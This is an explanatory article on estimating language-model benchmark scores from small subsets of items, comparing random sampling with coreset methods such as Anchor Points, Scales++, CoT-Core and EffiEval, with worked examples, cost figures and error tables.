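# Testing language models on fewer benchmark questions: subset selection methods and the dispute over their foundations

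## What it means to shrink a benchmark

A benchmark for language models is a fixed collection of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. MMLU, one of the most widely used, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs that a model has to fix. To score a model, evaluators run it on the whole collection, mark every answer and report the average. This takes money and computing time, sometimes a lot of both, so since about 2024 researchers have worked seriously on estimating the average from a small part of the collection.

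In this literature, an *item* is one question or task with its scoring rule, and a model's *full score* is its average result over all items. Researchers run the *target model*, the new model under test, on only a *subset* of the items, also called a *coreset*. They often also have complete results from older models, the *source models*, in a *response matrix*, a table with one row per model and one column per item. The invented example below uses 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

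| Source model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 83% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

All four source models get items 1 and 5 right and item 6 wrong, so they differ only on items 2, 3 and 4. An evaluator could therefore run a new model on those three items alone, add two points for the easy ones, and divide by six. For each source model, this gives exactly its score on all six items, whereas averaging the three items alone would give model D 0% instead of 33%. But if a fifth model could answer all six items correctly, the formula would give it only 83%, the highest score it allows, because it counts item 6 as wrong without running it.

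Real matrices of model results are much larger and have many blank cells, since few organisations can afford to run every old model on every question. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) compiles data on more than 4,400 models and 21,500 questions, and its method allows for these gaps.

### What a full run costs

The usual reference point for the cost of running a full benchmark is HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released in 2022. *Language Models are Changing AI* (Bommasani, Liang and Lee, 2022) reports that it took 17 million model calls and over 12 billion tokens, the word fragments by which companies charge. *Toward a unified framework for data-efficient evaluation of large language models* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites $38,001 in fees to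 commercial providers and about 19,500 hours on graphics processors for the open models, across 30 models in total. The fees ranged from $85 for the cheapest commercial model to $10,926 for the most expensive, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

HELM's cost per question was low by current standards. Its calls averaged about 700 tokens, question and answer together. Reasoning models use far more because they write out long working before they answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its Intelligence Index in September 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting used 27,000 output tokens and cost $3.26 per task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score but used 78,000 tokens and cost $7.63 per task. *MedHELM* (2025), a suite of 35 medical benchmarks, had already shown a similar difference, with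 upper estimates of $1,806 and $1,722 for evaluating two reasoning models and $805 for the cheapest conventional one.

Agents cost even more to test because they work through each task in many steps, reading files, running commands and revising when something fails, and every step uses paid tokens. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and that one pass over its sister benchmark SWE-bench Multimodal costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models. The 300-task evaluation in *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of work on websites, cost between $166 and about $800 depending on the model and the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) left one model out of one web benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. The whole project,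 which ran nine models on nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000.

These prices cover a single run, but agents can behave differently each time, so measuring their reliability requires repeating each task. Hugging Face calculates that eight runs would raise the cost from $40,000 to roughly $320,000. Developers also test the same model repeatedly during training. The research group EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models in its Pythia family, giving 2,464 checkpoints that could be tested on each benchmark.

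### Three parts of every method

Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, surveyed attempts to lower these bills. They found 119 papers up to their cutoff of 9 August 2026, and date 8 of them to 2024, 41 to 2025 and 70 to 2026. They use the formal publication date where there is one, so a few of the 2024 papers had already circulated as preprints in 2023. Of the 119, 51 cut down one benchmark by fixing the subset before the main run, 14 do the same across several benchmarks at once, 36 use results to decide what to run next or when to stop, and 18 study whether benchmarks can be shortened at all.

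Different as they look, the methods are easier to compare if one takes each of them apart into three decisions.

An evaluator can select the items to run at random, by their content, or by how past models did on them, or can choose each new item based on the answers so far.

The *recovery rule* turns results on the subset into an estimate of the full score. It may be a plain average, a weighted average in which one item stands for a group of similar ones, or a statistical model that predicts the answers to the items left out. In the invented example, the rule was "add two and divide by six".

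An estimate of 67% is of little use if the reader cannot tell whether the true figure might be 60%. The invented example included no range that would settle this. Wu and colleagues observe that most earlier work on small subsets also aims at a single best estimate, without a range that holds even if the underlying statistical model is wrong.

Following Ling and colleagues, let *U* be all the items, *S* the subset, *Y* the results, and *Z* any extra information, such as a response matrix. A full evaluation computes *G*(*Y* on *U*), where *G* is usually the average. A shortened one computes *R*(*Y* on *S*, *Z*), where *R* is the recovery rule. The method succeeds if the two numbers differ by no more than some tolerance ε and the shortened evaluation costs less. This definition excludes deleting items because they are faulty or because models can guess the answers from the wording of the options.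 Such deletions may also make a benchmark smaller and cheaper, but the researchers who make them accept that scores will change. Ling and colleagues call this benchmark repair, and a repaired benchmark needs its own validation.

Whether a smaller benchmark costs less also depends on the cost of the response matrix *Z*, which may not be free. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. At that price, a team that builds a response matrix from 30 source models spends $24,000. If it then tests each new model on a tenth of the tasks, it saves $720 per model and breaks even at the 34th. Public leaderboards often provide the matrix for free, which is why so much of this research uses them. A new benchmark has no past results, a situation researchers call a *cold start*, so no method that learns from older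 models can be used on it.

### The baseline: a random sample

The simplest method is to draw items at random, report the average score, and calculate the uncertainty with a textbook formula. It needs no source models and no knowledge of the items, and any other method must outperform it to justify the extra work.

A model whose true score is 70% scores 1 on a randomly drawn item with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, so the variance of a single result is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The average of *n* independent draws has variance 0.21/*n*. The square root of that variance is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the sample average and the true score. It is √(0.21/50), or about 6.5 points, for 50 items and about 4.6 points for 100.

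Because *n* is under a square root, doubling the number of items divides the error by only about 1.4, and halving the error takes four times as many items. The table below extends this to other values of *n*, with the usual 95% range (1.96 standard errors either way) and the cost at the $7.63 per task that Artificial Analysis measured for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Items run | Standard error | 95% range | Cost |
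|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 points | ± 12.7 | $382 |
| 100 | 4.6 points | ± 9.0 | $763 |
| 400 | 2.3 points | ± 4.5 | $3,052 |
| 1,600 | 1.1 points | ± 2.2 | $12,208 |

Rival models at the top of a leaderboard often score within two or three points of each other. At these prices, a random sample large enough to tell them apart costs thousands of dollars per model, which is the economic case for choosing questions by a better method than random sampling. The error also depends somewhat on the score. With 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points for a model that scores 50% and 3 points for one that scores 90%.

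Papers in this field mostly report a slightly different quantity, the *estimation gap*, which is the absolute difference between the estimated and the true full score, averaged over the target models. For a random sample, the average absolute error is about 0.8 of the standard error, so at a true score of 70% the gap is about 5.2 points with 50 items and 3.7 with 100. For models around 70%, a method that reduces the gap to 3 points with 100 items saves about 50 items, since a random sample would need about 150 to do as well.

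### Two targets

So far "the true score" has meant the score on the benchmark as it stands, and Wu and colleagues define their target this way. They treat the benchmark as a closed bank of questions, each of which the model gets either right or wrong, so a full run would give the exact accuracy. The only uncertainty comes from testing the model on some of the questions and not others. The *coverage* of a *confidence interval*, a range meant to contain the true accuracy, is then how often the interval would contain that accuracy if the random selection were repeated many times. For a 95% interval, this should be at least 95% of the time.

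A reader may instead care how the model would do on further questions of the same kind. The benchmark is then itself a sample, so running all of it still leaves sampling error. For a model at 70%, a full run of a medium-sized benchmark of 1,000 items gives the exact score on those items, but it estimates the expected score on the wider population with a standard error of 1.4 points. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents at a computer's command line, has only 89 tasks, so the standard error for one complete pass at 70% is 4.9 points. That makes the full run slightly less precise than the 100-item sample in the table.

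Wu and colleagues prefer the closed bank because the wider target requires assuming that benchmark questions resemble a random draw from what users will ask. They think benchmarks seldom meet this assumption, since benchmark creators pick questions deliberately, often for being tricky. But hardly anyone chooses a model for its performance on the benchmark questions themselves. Both points seem right, so an interval can't be interpreted until its author states the target. The interval around the bank score can be narrow even when performance on new questions is quite uncertain.

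Some models answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so even a full run is one draw from many possible runs. Ling and colleagues therefore distinguish recovering one complete table of outcomes from estimating expected accuracy, and note that an interval for expected accuracy need not contain the score of another full run.

### How researchers test a shortcut

Testing a shortcut requires target models whose full scores researchers already know. They remove such a model from the response matrix, build the method from the remaining source models, give it only the target's results on the subset, and compare its estimate with the target's full score. The choice of targets matters a lot. If the targets resemble the source models, as when researchers split a leaderboard at random, the comparison tests *interpolation*. If the targets are stronger than every source model, it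 tests *extrapolation*, which is the situation a laboratory faces with a new flagship model. The fifth model in the invented example, which solved item 6, was a small case of extrapolation.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, build the harder test from ordinary leaderboard data. They rank the models by true average, draw the source models only from the bottom 50% or 70%, and test only on the top 30%. Other researchers hold back a whole family of related models, or every model released after a certain date. One method can perform quite differently across these tests. Ling and colleagues, citing work by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, warn that when new models differ greatly from old ones, random sampling can remain competitive with methods that learn from past results.

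Besides the estimation gap, researchers measure whether the subset puts models in the right order, using a *rank correlation* that runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (exactly right). Kendall's version is the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With five models there are ten pairs, so if the subset swaps one pair, the result is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Spearman's version correlates the two lists of ranks. Neither measures the size of the errors, so a method that overrates every model by ten points has a perfect rank correlation.

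The large savings quoted for this field often refer to preserving the ranking of models. Hugging Face reports that the computation for conventional question-and-answer benchmarks can be cut by 99% or more with nearly the same ranking, but that agent benchmarks, where the money now goes, can be cut only by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

The dispute is over what justifies trusting the estimate. Liao and colleagues object that methods that run only a subset of the questions rest on experimental observation and rules of thumb, without a "principled methodological foundation". They propose to base these methods on item response theory, a family of statistical models in which the chance of a right answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. Wu and colleagues instead choose questions at random with known probabilities, which gives a guarantee that holds even if every theory about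 how models answer questions is wrong.

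## Coresets: choosing representative items in advance

The simplest alternative to a random sample is to choose a better subset once, before the new model answers anything, and give every model the same items. The argument for such a coreset is that benchmarks are repetitive. A model that can solve one problem about the speed of a train can usually solve another, so running both adds little. One can represent both if the final average counts it twice.

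Ling and colleagues cite studies of MMLU, GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and LongBench (questions about long documents) in which fewer than a fifth of the items gave results close to those of the full set. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) uses item response theory to choose only 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions.

"Coreset" has a stricter meaning in the field it comes from. *Introduction to Core-sets* (Feldman, 2020) surveys small summaries of a dataset that come with a proof of how the error depends on the summary's size. A typical task is to add up the distances from every data point to the nearest of several centres, and the summary must give nearly the right sum wherever the centres are placed. For a benchmark, the target model takes the place of the centres, so the proof would have to hold for any model. No fixed subset can have such a proof without assumptions about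 the models, because a model might answer only the chosen items correctly. Designers of benchmark coresets instead expect that items that were alike for past models, or that are alike in content, will be alike for the next model too.

### Anchor Points

*Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) turned this expectation into a procedure that later researchers have often borrowed or used as a baseline. It starts from a response matrix for at least ten source models on classification tasks, in which a model picks one of a few labels. Each cell holds the model's *confidence*, the probability it gives to the correct label, instead of a 1 or a 0. The procedure has four steps.

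1. Describe each item by the source models' confidences on it, and compare items by correlation. If the models that are confident on one item are also the ones that are confident on another, the correlation is near 1 and the distance between the items, 1 minus the correlation, is near 0.
2. Choose as many representatives as the budget allows, so that the distances from every item to its nearest representative add up to as little as possible. This is the *k-medoids* problem, and solving it sorts the items into clusters, one around each representative.
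3. Run the target model on the representatives and on nothing else.
4. Multiply each result by the share of the benchmark that falls in that cluster, and add up.

Suppose a benchmark's ten items form clusters of five, three and two, and the target gets the three representatives right, wrong and right.

| Cluster | Weight | Result on the representative | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 items | 0.5 | right (1) | 50 points |
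| 3 items | 0.3 | wrong (0) | 0 points |
| 2 items | 0.2 | right (1) | 20 points |
| **Estimate** | | | **70%** |

A plain average of the three results would give 67%. The weighted estimate is exact if the target's average score in every cluster matches its result on the representative. Suppose the target fails two of the five items in the first cluster and solves one of the three in the second. Its true score is then 60%, so the estimate is ten points too high, even though the errors in the two clusters partly cancel. With three representatives, the estimate can only be 0, 20, 30, 50, 70, 80 or 100%, and one careless error on the first representative lowers it by 50 points.

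Vivek and colleagues reduce this problem by taking a weighted average of the probabilities the model gives to the correct labels, instead of scoring each answer as right or wrong. If the target model gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, and the items have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its score is 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.65. This score doesn't estimate accuracy, because a model that always gives 0.6 to the correct one of two labels gets every question right but scores 0.6. They therefore propose the score only for ranking models.

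Another reason it can't be read as an accuracy is that correlation doesn't reflect how difficult the items are. If every source model is less confident on item B than on item A by the same margin, the two items correlate perfectly, and A can represent B although B is harder.

The predictor variant deals with this by fitting a straight line for each item that the target will not run. The line is fitted across the source models and predicts their confidence on that item from their confidence on the representative. The fit uses log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a line fitted to raw confidences could predict values below 0 or above 1. Suppose the line for item B is "the log-odds on the representative, minus 1". If the target has a confidence of 0.9 on the representative, the prediction for B is 0.77. If it has 0.7, the prediction is 0.46, which in a two-label task counts as a wrong answer.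 So the target can get the representative right and still be predicted to get the harder item wrong. An evaluator can use the predictions for all the items to estimate accuracy or to look for the parts of the benchmark where the model is weak.

### What the experiments found

The original tests used 87 combinations of model and prompt, with models ranging from fine-tuned versions of BERT, an early language model, to GPT-3.5. They covered six tasks from GLUE, an older collection of language tests such as judging whether a film review is positive. On each task, two to seven underlying patterns were enough to reproduce the confidences of all 87 combinations with an average error of about 0.09, which confirmed the redundancy.

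Vivek and colleagues drew ten of the 87 models as sources and ranked the other 77 with subsets of 1 to 30 items, repeating this 100 times. They in effect averaged the Kendall rank correlation over those subset sizes. The weighted score reached 0.612, the predictor 0.571 and random items 0.528. Counting separate tests within each family of models, the weighted score beat random items in 29 of 30 settings. The gain is largest for tiny subsets. Three representatives out of 872 film reviews gave a correlation of 0.68, which means they identified the better of two models 84% of the time, compared with 67% for three random reviews. The gain persisted when ten free models served as sources for ranking OpenAI's paid ones, with a correlation of 0.573 against 0.502 for random items.

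The predictor's results are more mixed. In the showcase example, 30 representatives were enough to predict Falcon-7B's confidence on the other 842 reviews with an average error of 0.09, and the predicted label matched the model's own label 92% of the time. Across all targets and tasks, ten representatives gave 80% agreement. A simpler method, which runs the target on ten random items, finds the source model with the most similar answers, and copies that model's answers for the remaining items, reached 79%.

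The advantage over random items shrinks as the subset grows. In 19 of the 30 settings, a random sample caught up with the weighted score before 100 items, and in five of those it went ahead. On six MMLU subjects, with only seven source and seven target models, the weighted score still beat random items on average (0.445 against 0.378), but the predictor did worse than random (0.336). Both variants did much worse than random on Global Facts, which asks for isolated statistics, because knowing one statistic is no sign of knowing another.

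Random sampling catches up with clustering as the sample grows because it has no systematic error. Its result differs from the full score only by chance, and this chance error shrinks with more items. Clustering removes much of the chance error but adds a systematic error wherever the target model behaves differently from the source models inside a cluster, and extra items may do little to remove it. Chance error matters more with ten items, while systematic error matters more with a thousand.

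*CoT-Core* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline that clusters MMLU questions by which of 25 source models answered them correctly, then estimates the scores of 100 other models. With 1% of the questions, about 140, the estimation gap was 3.0 points, against 3.3 for a random sample. With larger subsets the baseline did worse than random sampling, with a gap of 2.0 points against 1.5 at 5% of the questions and 1.6 against 0.6 at 20%.

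The method therefore depends on whether the source models resemble the target. Vivek and colleagues write that they have no rigorous theory for choosing source models, but offer the rule of thumb that a varied set works best.

### Describing items by what they ask

Anchor Points has nothing to cluster in a cold start, when no earlier model results are available, so several groups have tried describing the items by their content instead. Ling and colleagues think this approach gives up useful information but may work better when new models behave differently from old ones.

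The most obvious way to describe a question is by its text. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar wording and meaning lie close together. These embeddings are a poor guide to which questions a model will get right. When Vivek and colleagues clustered the GLUE items with a general-purpose embedding, the average rank correlation was 0.327, far below the 0.528 for random items. They also found that high-school and college physics questions, which share more vocabulary than any other pair among their six MMLU subjects, were often not close together when compared by which models solved them.

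*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) describes each item by the abilities it requires. OpenAI's GPT-4o rates every item from 0 to 5 on 16 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the social sciences. The method then compresses the 16 ratings to three dimensions, groups the items with *k-means* (a standard clustering method that puts each item in the group whose centre is nearest) and runs the target model on the item nearest each centre.

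The recovery rule takes a weighted average of two estimates. The first is the cluster-weighted average from the ten-item example. For the second, Bean and colleagues fit 16 curves to the target's results on the subset and average the curves' predictions for each remaining item. Each curve gives the chance of a right answer at each level of a single ability. The clustering estimate gets a weight of *b*²/(*b*² + *v*), where *b* is the estimated systematic error of the curves and *v* is the estimated variance of the clustering estimate. If *b* is 3 points and the clustering estimate has a standard deviation of 4 points, *v* is 16 and the weight is 9/25, or 36%.

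They tested this on the first Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks with 28,659 items in total. The targets were the 95 most recent of 395 models. The table gives the estimation gap in points. "Lite" is a cheaper version in which a small neural network imitates GPT-4o's ratings. The random baseline draws items from the six benchmarks in proportion to their size.

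| Items run | Random | Scales++ | Scales++ Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 (0.25%) | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 143 (0.5%) | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 287 (1%) | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 573 (2%) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The reported error of 3.2 points from 0.25% of the leaderboard is correct, and it is one point lower than the error from random sampling. Beyond that, the method has little advantage over random sampling. Bean and colleagues note that one or the other of their two versions has the lowest error at each of the three smaller subset sizes, but an evaluator has to choose a version beforehand, and neither beats random sampling at all three.

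Scales++ also appears to save less than the claimed eighteen-fold reduction suggests. That figure compares 16 rating calls per item with running 300 source models, whose results for this leaderboard are already public. Random sampling would need about 124 items to reach a gap of 3.2 points, so Scales++ saves roughly 52 calls per target model. Rating the whole leaderboard takes about 459,000 calls. If all calls count equally, as Bean and colleagues assume, it would take nearly 9,000 target models to save that many. The Lite version mostly avoids this problem because it rates everything in under 20 minutes, but its gain in accuracy is smaller.

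The method makes more sense on a benchmark that is new and expensive to run. Bean and colleagues tested six recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions with no public item-level results. With 1% of the questions, the gap was 3.5 points, against 5.3 for random sampling, which would need more than twice as many questions to match it. With 2%, the gap was 2.9 against 3.2, and the clustering estimate on its own did worse than random sampling, at 3.4. Six models is a small test, but it is close to a laboratory's situation with a new model, because the models are strong and the rating model can't answer most of the questions.

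CoT-Core, the method that gives Pan and colleagues' paper its name, describes each question by the reasoning used to answer it. Phi-4, a mid-sized open model from Microsoft, writes out its reasoning on every question. An embedding model then turns each question and its reasoning together into a vector, k-means groups the vectors, and the item nearest each centre joins the subset. Phi-4's answers need not be correct. The aim is to group questions that require the same solution method, even when their wording differs.

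In one example, a question about a bubble chamber and another about a spherical particle detector are far apart when only their text is compared (a distance of 0.55). Both depend on relativistic time dilation, and the distance falls to 0.21 when the reasoning is included. In another example, including the reasoning increases the distance between two questions about the same kind of spotted star from 0.20 to 0.39, because one is about the energy levels of atoms and the other about how much light a planet blocks.

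Pan and colleagues measured the gap on 100 held-out models and four benchmarks, using subsets of 1% to 20% of the items. CoT-Core had a smaller gap than random sampling in 15 of 19 comparisons, though the difference was usually small.

| Benchmark | Share of items | Random | CoT-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1% | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| GSM8K | 20% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| MMLU | 5% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| MMLU | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
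| GPQA | 5% | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| GPQA | 20% | 5.4 | 5.2 |

The largest improvement is on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA with a subset of ten, but even the better method is off by more than ten points there. Writing out the reasoning also requires one complete run of the benchmark, though a small model can do it. A model with one billion parameters did about as well as one with 72 billion, with differences well within the noise.

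### Covering as much as possible

Clustering is one way to make a subset representative. Another is to define a measure of how much of the benchmark a subset covers, then look for the subset with the highest value. There are far too many possible subsets to check them all, but for one family of coverage measures, a simple shortcut provably finds a reasonably good one.

The family consists of *submodular* functions, which have diminishing returns. Write *f*(*S*) for the coverage of a subset *S*. The function is submodular if adding an item *v* to a small subset *S* gains at least as much as adding it to any larger subset *T* that contains *S*:

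*f*(*S* ∪ {*v*}) − *f*(*S*) ≥ *f*(*T* ∪ {*v*}) − *f*(*T*).

The shortcut is the greedy algorithm, which starts with an empty subset and repeatedly adds the item that increases *f* the most. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if *f* is submodular, is zero for the empty subset and never decreases when an item is added, the greedy subset achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best coverage possible with that many items.

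The greedy algorithm does not always find the best subset. For example, item A might cover skills 1, 2, 3 and 4, item B skills 1, 2 and 5, and item C skills 3, 4 and 6. With a budget of two items, the algorithm picks A first because it covers the most skills. B and C would then each add only one new skill, so the chosen pair covers five skills. Choosing B and C would have covered all six.

In Wang, Ying and colleagues' *EffiEval* (2025), the "skills" are neurons. Wang and colleagues run one open model, the *indicator*, on the whole benchmark and record which of its neurons contribute strongly to each answer. A subset's coverage is the number of different neurons that at least one of its items activates, and the greedy algorithm picks the items. The recovery rule is a plain average over the chosen items. Wang and colleagues say they want to preserve the ranking of models, not their scores,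 because a subset with a different mix of topics or difficulties will shift every score.

They tested 17 models on four benchmarks. The results below use 100 items from each benchmark, with Llama-3.1-8B as the indicator for three of them.

| Benchmark | Kendall, random | Kendall, EffiEval | Gap, random | Gap, EffiEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.874 | 0.959 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.865 | 0.874 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
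| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.910 | 0.925 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| MMLU | 0.858 | 0.891 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

Here EffiEval ranks models better than a random sample on all four benchmarks, and much better on GSM8K, but its estimates of their GSM8K scores are less accurate. When Wang and colleagues chose the subset size by looking for a range where the ranking stays stable, the error in its scores was larger than random sampling's on three of the four benchmarks. On GSM8K the error was 4.4 points, against 2.4 for random sampling. EffiEval may therefore suit someone who wants to know which of several models is best, but not someone who wants to know their scores.

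The choice of indicator also matters. On MMLU, 2,082 questions chosen with the Llama indicator gave a gap of 0.9 points, the same as random sampling. The same number chosen with Qwen2.5-7B gave a gap of 10.9 points, and the ranking was also worse than random. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the Qwen models leading the algorithm to select some easy questions. An evaluator with a new benchmark could not have predicted this without running several models on the full benchmark.

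Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, go back to text, but with more of it. They embed each prompt together with its reference answer, its test cases or whatever else the benchmark uses for marking. Their measure of coverage is *facility location*, named after the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby:

*f*(*A*) = Σᵢ maxⱼ∈*A* *w*ᵢⱼ.

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between items *i* and *j*, with negative values set to zero. Each item in the benchmark contributes its similarity to the closest item in the subset *A*. This is nearly the k-medoids objective of Anchor Points, except that it sums similarities instead of distances. Yao and colleagues set the similarity between items from different benchmarks to zero, so that a coding problem can't represent a history question. They also keep only the strongest similarities, because otherwise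 the first few items chosen would be slightly similar to everything and later choices would hardly matter.

This test has the widest range of tasks of the four. It covers 35 benchmarks with 61,498 prompts, and 18 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The recovery rule averages the selected items within each benchmark and then averages the benchmarks. With 80 prompts in total, the estimated overall score was off by 5.0% of its true value, compared with 8.4% for random selection. For a model that scores 60%, those errors are about 3 and 5 percentage points. Within single categories such as coding or mathematics, the errors were much larger, at 14% compared with 21% for random selection, because errors in different categories partly cancel in the overall score. With 200 prompts, the overall errors were 5.3% and 7.9%.

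Picking the hardest prompts gave errors near 70%. A subset chosen for difficulty is good at exposing weak models, but it can't be used to estimate an average unless the recovery rule corrects for the difficulty.

Two features of this test make the method look better against random selection than it should. First, Yao and colleagues describe their method as using no model results, which is true of how it chooses items, but they tuned the setting that decides how many similarities to keep on the scores of 12 of the 18 models. A team with a new benchmark would have to guess that setting. Second, the random baseline draws prompts uniformly, although MMLU and its successor MMLU-Pro make up 42% of the prompts and the overall score counts all 35 benchmarks equally. A draw of 80 prompts would include a problem from a 30-problem contest about once in 25 tries. Random selection's error also barely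 fell between 80 and 200 prompts, whereas sampling noise alone would have shrunk by more than a third. Missing benchmarks are a likely explanation, and a random sample with a fixed number of prompts from each benchmark would have been a stronger baseline.

That may also explain why text embeddings perform well here and badly elsewhere. Within MMLU alone, Pan and colleagues found that clustering by question text gave a gap of 2.5 points with 20% of the questions, against 0.6 for random sampling. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with a different embedding model and 2,082 questions, where the gaps were 2.0 and 0.9 points. Text similarity seems useful for spreading a handful of items over very different tasks, but is much less useful for telling apart thousands of exam questions.

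### What the greedy guarantee covers

The 63% guarantee for EffiEval and facility location applies to coverage, not to the accuracy of the estimated scores. With the Qwen indicator, the greedy algorithm had the same guarantee as with Llama, but the estimated scores were ten points off.

To see what is missing, take the cluster-weighted estimate and write *y*ᵢ for the target's result on item *i* and *r*(*i*) for the item that represents it. The estimate replaces each *y*ᵢ with *y*ᵣ₍ᵢ₎, so with *N* items

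|estimate − full score| ≤ (1/*N*) Σᵢ |*y*ᵢ − *y*ᵣ₍ᵢ₎|.

For right-or-wrong items, the right-hand side is the share of items on which the target's result differs from its result on the item's representative. Coverage alone does not limit that share. A limit requires assuming that similar items give similar results, for instance that |*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ| is never more than some constant *L* times (1 − *w*ᵢⱼ). The error is then at most *L* × (1 − *f*(*A*)/*N*), so higher coverage gives a tighter bound.

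But the constant *L* has to hold for the target model, which nobody has run yet, and scoring answers as right or wrong makes it very large. If the target solves one of two items with a similarity of 0.95 and fails the other, *L* must be at least 20. With an average similarity of 0.9 between items and their representatives, the bound on the error is then 200 points, though the error cannot exceed 100. The argument also requires weighting each representative by the size of its cluster. Yao and colleagues instead take a plain average within each benchmark, so a prompt that represents 300 others counts the same as one that represents 20.

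Coverage does give a bound on prediction error in a related problem. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) chooses whole benchmarks to run and predicts a model's scores on the others by linear regression. It measures prediction quality by *R*², the share of the variation in the missing scores that the regression explains. If the similarity between two benchmarks is the squared correlation between their scores, coverage never exceeds the total variance that the regression explains. So with *N* benchmarks, *k* of them run and a coverage of *F*, *R*² is at least (*F* − *k*)/(*N* − *k*). For example, if five of 50 benchmarks are run and coverage is 41, *R*² is at least 36/45, or 0.8.

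This links coverage to accuracy, but only if the correlations are exactly right for the new models. Smola states that the guarantees apply to the objective calculated from estimated correlations, not to the actual accuracy of the predictions. The link also holds on average over models, so it guarantees nothing about a single unusual one. The greedy guarantee on its own is weak. If the best possible coverage were 41, it would guarantee only about 26, and the bound on *R*² would drop from 0.8 to 0.46. Smola reports that the greedy choice comes much closer to the best one in practice.

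The correlations have to be computed from the results of models that someone has already run. Methods designed for a cold start have no such results, so they cannot use the one setting discussed here in which coverage bounds an error.

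## Adaptive sampling and active learning: letting results decide what to run next

A coreset gives every model the same items, so it works only if new models succeed and fail on roughly the same items as old ones. If one model is good at arithmetic and weak on everyday situations, and another is the reverse, no small subset is likely to suit both equally well. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this mismatch on HellaSwag in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*. They chose representative items using the old (source) models' results, as Anchor Points does, and the average distance from an item to its representative was 10.09. When they measured the same distances using the new (target) models' results, the average rose to 12.48. This rise probably overstates the mismatch, because the clustering picks the representatives that suit the source models best, so the distance would rise somewhat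 even if the two groups of models were alike.

One response to this worry is to let the target model's own results decide which items it runs next. Bean and colleagues instead argue that selection should depend on what an item demands rather than on how particular models fail.

Researchers use "adaptive" loosely to mean choosing a sampling rule for each benchmark, choosing how many items each model runs, or choosing items based on earlier answers. Only the last two adapt to the model being tested.

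### A sampling rule for each benchmark

SubLIME, a framework from Hewlett Packard Labs, adapts to the benchmark rather than the model. *Data Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models and Text-to-Image Models* (Xu, Saranathan and colleagues, 2024) compares nine sampling rules. One draws items at random, and three use a measure of writing quality (spelling errors, word length or vocabulary variety). Five group the items by wording, using word counts or embeddings, and sample from the groups.

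SubLIME is a coreset method with nine selection rules. For each benchmark, it applies every rule at every subset size from 1% to 100%, scores a set of past models on each subset, and compares those scores with the models' full-benchmark scores. It then recommends a rule that reaches a correlation of about 0.9 with 5% to 25% of the items. Evaluators therefore choose the items before testing a new model and use the same items for every new model.

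The rules perform similarly. With 50 models and 10% of the items, scores from a random sample correlated with the full scores at 0.97 on GSM8K, 0.97 on ARC and 0.991 on MMLU. The best of the other eight rules reached 0.97, 0.98 and 0.996.

On MMLU, Xu and colleagues chose a rule for each of the 57 subjects. This gave a correlation of 0.98 using 1% of the questions, or about two or three per subject. High-school physics gets the spelling rule, college physics gets clusters of embeddings, and astronomy is one of seven subjects that get random sampling. These choices follow no obvious pattern and could be due to chance alone. If nine rules were equally good and their measured quality varied at random, the best-looking one would on average appear about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is. The procedure has no separate test models to check whether a chosen rule is good or just lucky.

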